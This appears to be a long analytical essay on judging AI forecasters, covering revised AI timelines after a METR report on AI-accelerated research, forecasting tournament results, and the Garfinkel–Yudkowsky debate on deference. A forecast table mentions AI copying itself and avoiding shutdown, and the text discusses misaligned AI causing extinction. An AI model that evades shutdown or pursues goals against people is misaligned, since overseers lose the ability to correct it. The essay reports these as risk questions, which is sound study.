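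Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (If the 80% is a share of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) Five days after METR's report, they reported that this fitted their forecasts badly. Even in the fastest version of their forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs and had been published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. By their reckoning, AI's contribution to its own progress was now about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, on much the same measure that had been furthest behind in February.

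The size of the failure depends on the estimated acceleration, which nobody outside Anthropic can check properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' AI systems are included. With 1.4x, the same arithmetic makes AI's contribution about 1.3x instead of 1.7x, which would be a much milder surprise.

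Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI contributed less to the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If experiment computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would explain a speedup of 1.24x. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI, their answers implied a much smaller benefit, enough to speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x. Multiplying the two effects gives a little under 1.4x. That would account for METR's lower figure but falls well short of 2x, though Tadepalli expects the true benefit of AI to be higher than the OpenAI survey implies.

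The scenario is still far ahead of reality on other measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. The task lengths in AI 2027 at 80% reliability were more than 100 times those either company saw in practice. AI research could speed up a lot while AI remains poor at long, messy tasks, so Naam's figures don't refute METR's. But they make it harder to say whether AI 2027 was too fast or too slow.

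### Keeping the calculation and filtering its results

Lifland and colleagues kept the forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. They left those inputs unchanged and threw out every simulated future that didn't match the speedup they had inferred from METR's report. Out of 10,000 futures in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would have had a speedup of 1.7x or more by November.

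They then looked at when the remaining futures reached a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point when a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, because that implied slower growth than most of the remaining futures had.

Filtering is ordinary Bayesian reasoning as long as some of the simulated futures resemble the real one. It can't detect that the calculation has the wrong structure, because it only compares futures that the calculation produced. Suppose an observer in August was 80% sure of the structure, and gave a speedup of 1.7x a 4% chance if the structure was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Since 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040, the observer's confidence in the structure should fall from 80% to about 44%. Other starting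 numbers would give a different result, as they did for Priya's theory, but it would be odd to take the February date at face value after a result that should have roughly halved one's trust in the calculation behind it.

The group seems to have seen this problem, since it also ran several much simpler extrapolations. Most pointed to the second half of 2027 and one to mid-2028. The group looked for the cause of the failure in the model's inputs and structure, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. One clue is that recent gains in AI capability must have sped up research more than earlier gains did. Another is that the surviving futures usually had AI with better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run.

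The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI's taste improves. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, rebuilt the calculation with two kinds of taste: knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, and knowing whether a measured gain has any real value. When both improved as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the projected date for AI to surpass top human experts at virtually everything was June 2027. When the second kind, which is harder to train, improved at a sixth of that rate, the date moved to February 2029. The November data aren't enough to determine which rate is right, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

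### Judgment did no better

Everyone in the group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The members also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

So the forecasters' judgments failed along with the calculation. In August, Kokotajlo had changed the calculation's date for coding automation by only a month, and the other two forecasters had adjusted away from what METR found. Lifland had moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the calculation's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He recognised that early results putting one new AI system's research taste level with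 that of human experts were a reason to expect automation sooner, but other considerations outweighed them.

Lifland's earlier override now looks worse too. In August 2026 he thought his 2030 date for a superhuman coder had turned out better than the old calculation's date of December 2028. But if AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, it can presumably replace programmers by then, and the old calculation will have been closer. Neither date has arrived, so the comparison could reverse again.

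None of this gives an observer a reason to trust the group's hunches more and its calculations less. Lifland's and Halstead's caution was sensible in general, since explicit calculations leave factors out, but those factors can speed things up as well as slow them down. They were allowing for factors that nobody had observed, whereas in Meehl's broken-leg example the forecaster knows a specific fact that the formula omits.

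Better evidence for Kokotajlo's judgment comes from before he had an elaborate calculation. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story based on existing trends and on reasoning about what people would try next. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he went through the results with an interviewer. He foresaw that companies would get better answers by letting AI systems run for longer, that the United States would restrict chip exports to China (though he expected this two years later than it happened), and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda, about how quickly new chip factories would open, and about companies training AI assistants on games such as Diplomacy.

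That is an impressive list for 2021, especially for a story with so many details that could go wrong. But he gave few probabilities, said that some of his predictions weren't precise enough to grade, and thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. The essay is good evidence that he can work out where a technology is heading, but weaker evidence about his dates, which the later calculations were meant to estimate.

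### What the swings say about the group

The group's medians moved later through 2025 and sooner through 2026. Good forecasts move somewhat as evidence arrives, but to many people these shifts look like evidence that the group's forecasts follow the mood. There is a way to test whether a forecast has moved too much. For a forecaster who responds correctly to evidence, the squared changes in a probability, added up until the answer is known, should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. That average is at most 0.25. In January, Kokotajlo gave even odds to automated coding by late 2029. By August he gave 90% to its arrival by April 2030, so his figure for late 2029 was probably a little under 90%. Even if he made that change in a single jump, its square is about 0.15, which is large but not excessive. Adding the swing of 2025 would raise the total, by an amount that can't be calculated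 from his medians alone.

The direction of the 2026 changes is more suspicious. Kokotajlo brought his dates forward in April, August and November. If a forecaster takes in all the evidence at once, the direction of his next change shouldn't be predictable, although three changes in the same direction will happen by luck a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report were making changes they should have made months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been open about their pace. In April the group noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did, but gave their views little weight. The November evidence supports those researchers' forecasts over the group's. Mowshowitz also thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%,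 and worries that some people are now overreacting.

Others were surprised in the same way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had realised or expected. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin describes finishing a piece on why experts' timelines had grown longer just as opinion shifted towards shorter ones. An observer who stops relying on the AI Futures Project because of November has few obvious alternatives apart from the company researchers, who have a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

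The group also deserves some credit for making its failure measurable. It published its inputs, its outputs and each member's departures from them, and it reported the 4% figure itself. A forecaster who had only said that AI might speed up research considerably would still have looked fine after November. If observers punish the group for its precision, as Dietvorst's participants punished the formula, other forecasters will learn to be vague.

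Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for their openness, but that isn't a reason to believe their new dates. They revised their model within days of the result it had to accommodate, and they haven't established why the old version failed. An observer could reasonably accept that they underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, yet have less confidence than they do in their new 2027 dates. Those dates may also be impossible to grade. Since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically possible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has held development back, the forecast will have failed. If companies or governments have slowed development, as the group is urging them to, the forecast can't be graded.

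## Whether accuracy about AI capabilities shows who is right about its dangers

An observer who is impressed by Kokotajlo's 2021 essay might take his warnings about AI more seriously as well. Another who noticed the miss in November might take them less seriously. Both would be relying on the same argument:

1. Someone who forecasts AI capabilities accurately over a few years has good judgment about AI.
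2. The same judgment produces that person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe over many decades.
3. So the risk estimates of accurate forecasters deserve more weight than other people's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* ends with the question of how much, if at all, to trust one side's view of the risk by 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about what AI is like in 2030. The institute left this open, but there is some evidence on both of the question's premises.

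### Accuracy and alarm in the XPT

XPT participants gave both short-range forecasts and risk estimates, so the organisers could check whether the accuracy of the forecasts was related to the risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations on the 38 resolved questions, a gap that could easily be chance.

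Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about AI's dangers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100: 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters. They define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether individual participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

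But a link between skill and alarm might not have shown up in the XPT even if it exists. If the correlation is 0.3 among forecasters in general, it would probably be smaller among XPT participants, most of whom were already skilled (educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant). If their skill varied half as much as that of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, the correlation would fall to about 0.16. Luck in the scores would reduce the visible correlation further. It would be about 0.09 if the 38 questions were independent and measured skill as well as the Good Judgment Project's did, and about 0.06 if they overlapped so much that they gave only as much information as ten independent questions.

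Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.09 takes around 900 people, and the XPT had at most 169. In a sample that small, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.8 would have produced a measured correlation between 0.2 and 0.34, which the XPT would probably have detected. So the result is evidence against a very strong link between accuracy and alarm, but hardly any evidence against a modest one.

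The questions were also poor at separating good forecasters from bad ones. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why two simple algorithms did so well. Most had nothing to do with AI, so someone could understand AI very well and still get a poor score by doing badly on questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and solar power.

### Why the experts did better on AI

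The more alarmed group predicted the four AI benchmark results more accurately. This is the best evidence in the XPT for giving that group more weight, but at least two possible explanations for it have little to do with judgment about danger.

One is optimism about technology. People who expect every technology to advance quickly will make better forecasts than more cautious people about the technologies that do, and worse forecasts about the rest. The experts overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did, which fits this pattern.

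Different experts answered those questions, though, so the explanation would have to be that specialists in general expect a lot from their own field. That may be because people who expect little from a field don't go into it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* offers some support. Experts and superforecasters usually predicted similar progress, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to predict more.

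The other explanation is that the more accurate forecasters knew the latest results. Some XPT participants forecast MATH scores without knowing that Minerva had just broken the record. Following the news closely helps a great deal with forecasting two years ahead, but much less with predicting whether AI systems in 2080 will want to harm anyone or whether anyone could stop them.

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is a reason to think that forecasters who are alarmed about AI aren't merely optimistic about its capabilities. Three-quarters of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at everything would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet their median forecasts for 2025 were too high on only one of the five benchmarks. A group that simply expected AI to do well at everything would have guessed too high more often.

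But the survey had no comparable group of unworried people answering the same questions, so it can't show that the alarmed are more accurate than others. Among the respondents, those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later (average scores of −0.014 and +0.059), but the gap could easily be due to chance. People can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean, which explains much of the disagreement between Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

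The first premise is partly right. Accurate short-range forecasts about AI show that the forecaster knows something about it, but a few correlated results aren't enough to tell how much.

### Does the same judgment produce the risk estimates?

The second premise is weaker. Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that closed within two years. In one large competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. An XPT forecast for 2100 covers a period more than 100 times as long. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a study by Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan that preceded the XPT, called for a new generation of forecasting tournaments for this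 kind of question.

People may also think differently when nobody will check the answer. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants who were most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to face an embarrassing score.

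On a more charitable reading, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people can use the same reasoning to expect an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2060. On either reading, the short-range scores don't test how the worried participants differ from the others.

Risk estimates may also reflect a person's view of the world more than their view of AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Karger says that XPT participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. He suggests that some people see the world as more fragile or expect less from regulators. If so, how accurately they forecast MATH or MMLU results is almost no evidence of whether they are right about the risks.

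Suppose an observer trusted the XPT's two groups equally and accepts the illustrative 7 to 1 in the experts' favor from the four AI results. The observer is now about 88% sure that the experts understand AI capabilities better. If the group that is better on capabilities is also the better guide to danger 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection, the experts' share of the weight on danger should be 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4, or about 58%. Averaging the two groups' medians with these weights raises the observer's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 7.1% to 7.8%. If the connection held 80% of the time, the estimate would be 9.3%.

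Both percentages for the connection are guesses. But even with the higher one, the observer doesn't move all the way to the experts' 12%, and someone who started with a firm view of their own would move less.

### What would change the two sides' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, to find out why. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

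The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030.

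The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement.

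The participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions and forecast the most promising ones. These are some of the group medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report:

| By 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a test of coding ability | 70% | 65% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
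| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 5% | 30% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |

The mathematics question is a counterexample to the idea that accuracy about capabilities favours the alarmed. The sceptics gave a yes twice the probability that the concerned group did. After what AI did in mathematics in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes, which favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. By the argument at the start of this section, an observer should therefore move towards the sceptics' estimate of the risk, about 0.1%. But the participants thought the question had little bearing on danger, since a yes would barely change the sceptics' estimate and would make the concerned group only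 slightly less worried.

Of all the questions, METR's would narrow the gap between the two sides the most. In a typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of that on average, or 5%.

That figure is what the participants expected. The sceptics gave METR's finding only a 1% chance, but their median risk estimate would rise tenfold if it happened. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will later put it above 1%, so a confident sceptic will always expect to move very little. The study also examined each question separately, and several surprises together might move people much further than any one.

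The last two rows of the table also bear on the second premise. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their views. For the concerned group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among people whose reasoning one trusts would mean that important new evidence had appeared. Even so, the results suggest that people defer a lot to others when they estimate risk, and an accurate record on capabilities is little evidence that a person defers to the right people.

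### How forecasters revised their views in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested how forecasters respond to fast progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it surveyed its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 a technology of the century (electricity) and 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture).

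| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress in the XPT, moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

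The survey also asked about AGI, which it defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. In both groups the median participant gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters therefore expected slightly faster progress, as they did on eight-hour software tasks.

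The new forecasts may also be too slow. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem four months after the 2026 survey.

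The superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, but that doesn't mean they became more alarmed. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, so a cure for most diseases and a catastrophe would both score highly. Seventy percent of superforecasters said AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

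### How soon, and how dangerous once here

A person's estimate of the risk by some date combines two beliefs: how likely very powerful AI is to arrive by then, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. A failed prediction about AI capabilities is directly relevant to the first belief but often irrelevant to the second.

Suppose Hugo thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will far surpass people by 2050, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 0.2%. Leila puts these chances at 80% and 25%, for an overall risk of 20%. Surprising progress then convinces both of them that such AI will certainly arrive by 2050. Hugo's overall estimate rises tenfold, to 2%, while Leila's rises only to 25%. Hugo was badly wrong about timing, and anyone who relied on his 0.2% should now use a much higher number. But his 2% estimate of the danger once such AI arrives may be as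 accurate as before, and the gap between his overall estimate and Leila's has grown from 19.8 to 23 percentage points.

The disagreement seems to be a mixture of the two. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

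That can't be the full explanation, because the thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm than the main forecast did. When the same people estimated the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The two groups also disagreed about how long powerful AI would take to become the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, centuries after they expected AI to be better than people at most mental work. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that there would be a long tail of tasks only people could do. An AI system that wins a medal or proves a theorem early suggests that AI will surpass people at most mental work sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about how long AI will then take to become the main force shaping the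 future.

If a forecaster expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, that counts against their estimate of the risk by any fixed date, because that estimate depends on timing. It also counts against plans that need the years the forecast wrongly allowed for. The faster progress can also make the danger itself slightly greater, if having less time to prepare makes things more likely to go wrong.

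A failed forecast about an AI capability is relevant to how dangerous AI will be when the capability is itself a step towards harm. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many of them had doubted that AI could give people with little training meaningful help with such weapons. Anyone who considered AI fairly safe for that reason can no longer rely on it, but the miss doesn't affect the view that AI is safe because AI systems have no motive to harm people.

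Faster progress can even lower someone's estimate of the danger. One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered theirs from 60% to 30%, partly because the reaction to recent AI systems had made international coordination and a slowdown seem more likely.

The same distinctions apply when AI progress is slower than an alarmed forecaster predicted. If Leila lowered her estimate of the chance of arrival by 2050 from 80% to 20%, her estimate of the overall risk by that date would fall from 20% to 5%. An observer should stop relying on her dates, but the delay alone would give little reason to doubt her 25% estimate of the risk given arrival, though the extra time to prepare might lower it.

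## Discounting a person's estimates and weighing their arguments

Nobody can check Leila's 25% estimate against a result in time for the check to be useful. An observer can decide how much to trust it by looking at how accurate her other estimates have been, or by asking for her reasons and judging those. A failed prediction affects these two kinds of evidence very differently.

### What a layperson can check

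The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone with no training in a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what third parties think of their competence, including degrees and other credentials;
- signs of self-interest or bias;
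- their track records.

A layperson will find it hard to weigh an expert's arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. This is weak evidence that the first expert knows more, since some people are just good at debating.

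Counting how many experts agree helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it's true as when it's false, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. A second, equally good expert who works separately and agrees raises the ratio to 16, but a disciple who would have agreed with the first either way leaves it at 4.

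Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only specialists can answer today. Hardly anyone can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something, even if the layperson can't tell what it is. Luck is an even less likely explanation when each question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug.

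This test works well for capability predictions, since anyone can find out in November whether an AI system has closed the accounts. It is poorly suited to predictions of catastrophe, because by the time a layperson could check one, it would be too late to act on the answer.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's five tests mostly help people who already trust the right experts. When a dispute lasts, each side denies that the other's successes were real or relevant, and only an expert can judge who is right. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that if track records could easily settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it already.

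His objection is strong for warnings about danger, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong or people may have listened to it. It is weaker for predictions that AI will have a certain capability by a certain date, because nobody seriously disputes results such as AI winning Olympiad gold. But experts do dispute how relevant such results are to danger, and a layperson again can't tell which experts are right.

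### Garfinkel's case against extra deference to Yudkowsky

The fullest public argument about one AI thinker's record began in June 2022 with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently started to say in public that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) replied that people estimating this risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about it at length, but that Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading. Garfinkel took the danger seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

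He considered two of his examples fairly clear failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology (machinery that can build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to wipe out humanity unless somebody built superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

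The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and writes a program that can improve itself without needing much computing power. The program then becomes vastly more capable in a short time. Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons far too weak for so extreme a forecast. One was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel answered that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to turn into a mind.

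Garfinkel's other complaints were about how strongly Yudkowsky had believed certain arguments. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's opinion, the case for it still had important gaps. In 2016 Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about consistent preferences and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

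Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many people already gave Yudkowsky's views great weight, and because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

### A one-sided list of old mistakes

Critics replied that they could write a similar list about any leading figure in the same movement. If they're right, the list is very weak evidence of overconfidence. Suppose 90% of overconfident thinkers with decades of published writing have left enough material for such a list. If 80% of well-calibrated ones have too, the likelihood ratio in favour of overconfidence is only about 1.1. If only 30% have, it is 3. To find out which percentage is closer, somebody would have to compile the same kind of list for other people.

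Garfinkel later admitted that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. For the post, he used the examples that first came to mind. He also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main conclusion. Two obvious reasons to defer to Yudkowsky are that he may have thought about AI risk longer than anyone and that he developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had set the bad predictions against these reasons without working out how much each should count.

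Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction was relevant. One critic had compared it to a silly school essay, and another reader could fairly add that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early work. Garfinkel answered that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The prediction also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022.

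The resemblance makes the old prediction relevant, but 23 years is a long time, and an observer would learn more from what Yudkowsky has predicted since. Two of his later views have done fairly well. He gave AI a better chance of Olympiad gold than Paul Christiano did, and he thought the Biological Anchors date was too late. Neither question had an answer in June 2022, so Garfinkel could not have counted these views as successes, but an observer in 2026 should count them.

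### The price of original work

In reply, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that most people with cleaner records got them by never making any big claims, often because they couldn't come up with the early insights themselves. Hindsight makes those insights look easier than they were. He also thought it counted heavily in Yudkowsky's favor that so many thoughtful people had moved towards his views over the previous decade.

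Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who works only on extremely difficult questions can end up with a worse record than a less able colleague. A ranking by accuracy would then favour whoever picked the easier questions.

But the difficulty of the work explains only why someone has many wrong ideas, not why they were so sure of them. Suppose two researchers publish the same ten original hypotheses, and one hypothesis turns out to be right. The first researcher gave each hypothesis a 10% chance, and the second gave each 90%. They were equally original and contributed the same discovery, but their average Brier scores (on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.73. An observer should read both researchers but use only the first one's probabilities.

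In his answer to Ngo, Garfinkel also separated the question of whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker from the question of whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He added that their community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so what mattered now was whether the risk was more like 5% or 99%. He accepted that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference than others, all else being equal. But the first person to believe a theory may have believed it before there was good evidence, and may be too attached to it to notice problems. People who were dismissive at first and later came round have at least shown that they can change their minds.

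Original thinkers may need some overconfidence to spend years on an idea that everyone else dismisses. That would be a good reason to forgive Yudkowsky's 99%, but it wouldn't make the number more accurate.

Ngo also worried about what happens if observers reward only good scores. Some people publish what their own reasoning implies, while others publish an all-things-considered judgment that takes everyone else's opinions into account. The second group will usually score better. If observers defer only to that group, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the few who do the original thinking lose their influence.

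Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence and then giving the corrected views a lot of weight. In his example, a grant's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of and other researchers give 10%. An observer who follows Garfinkel and gives Yudkowsky no special weight would use a figure of about 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's 90% to 45% and give it a weight of 30%, which gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 20.5%. That makes the grant about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference for a decision this uncertain.

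Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the exact number sometimes matters enormously. He took Yudkowsky's estimate of doom from AI to be about 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in all the others. At 50%, it matters in half. Ngo replied that nobody should take one number from a worldview and ignore the rest, since Yudkowsky also thought extra money would do very little about AI.

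Shah is right about anyone who adopts the 99.99% outright. The figure causes much less trouble for an observer who averages it with other estimates. If the observer gives Yudkowsky's figure 30% of the weight and an estimate of 10% the other 70%, the chance of doom is 37%, and pandemic prevention keeps 63% of its value. The weight still matters, because giving Yudkowsky's figure 10% of the weight would make the chance of doom 19%.

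### How Garfinkel's examples look in 2026

The first two examples have only got worse with age. Nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky described still doesn't exist, and the last year in his range for his own team's AI was 2020. (The original passage did call the range only a guess that depended on funding.)

The 2008 prediction was badly wrong about the role of computing power in AI's development. The improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and companies have built giant data centres to supply it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 attempt to score the whole debate, puts Hanson probably a little ahead, though a reader who weights the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel considers a dead end.

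Yudkowsky does better if the question is how much computing power a trained AI needs to run. Planned Obsolescence estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading AI system uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token (a word or part of one) it produces. The system would therefore have to produce 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child's brain. But the team in the basement would also have had to create the AI.

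It's too early to say whether Yudkowsky was wrong about how suddenly AI would improve. In November, METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. This looks like a mild version of the self-improvement he described, although it is happening at one of the world's largest AI companies. Yudkowsky was nearly 30 at the time of the debate, so we can't excuse this example as a youthful error.

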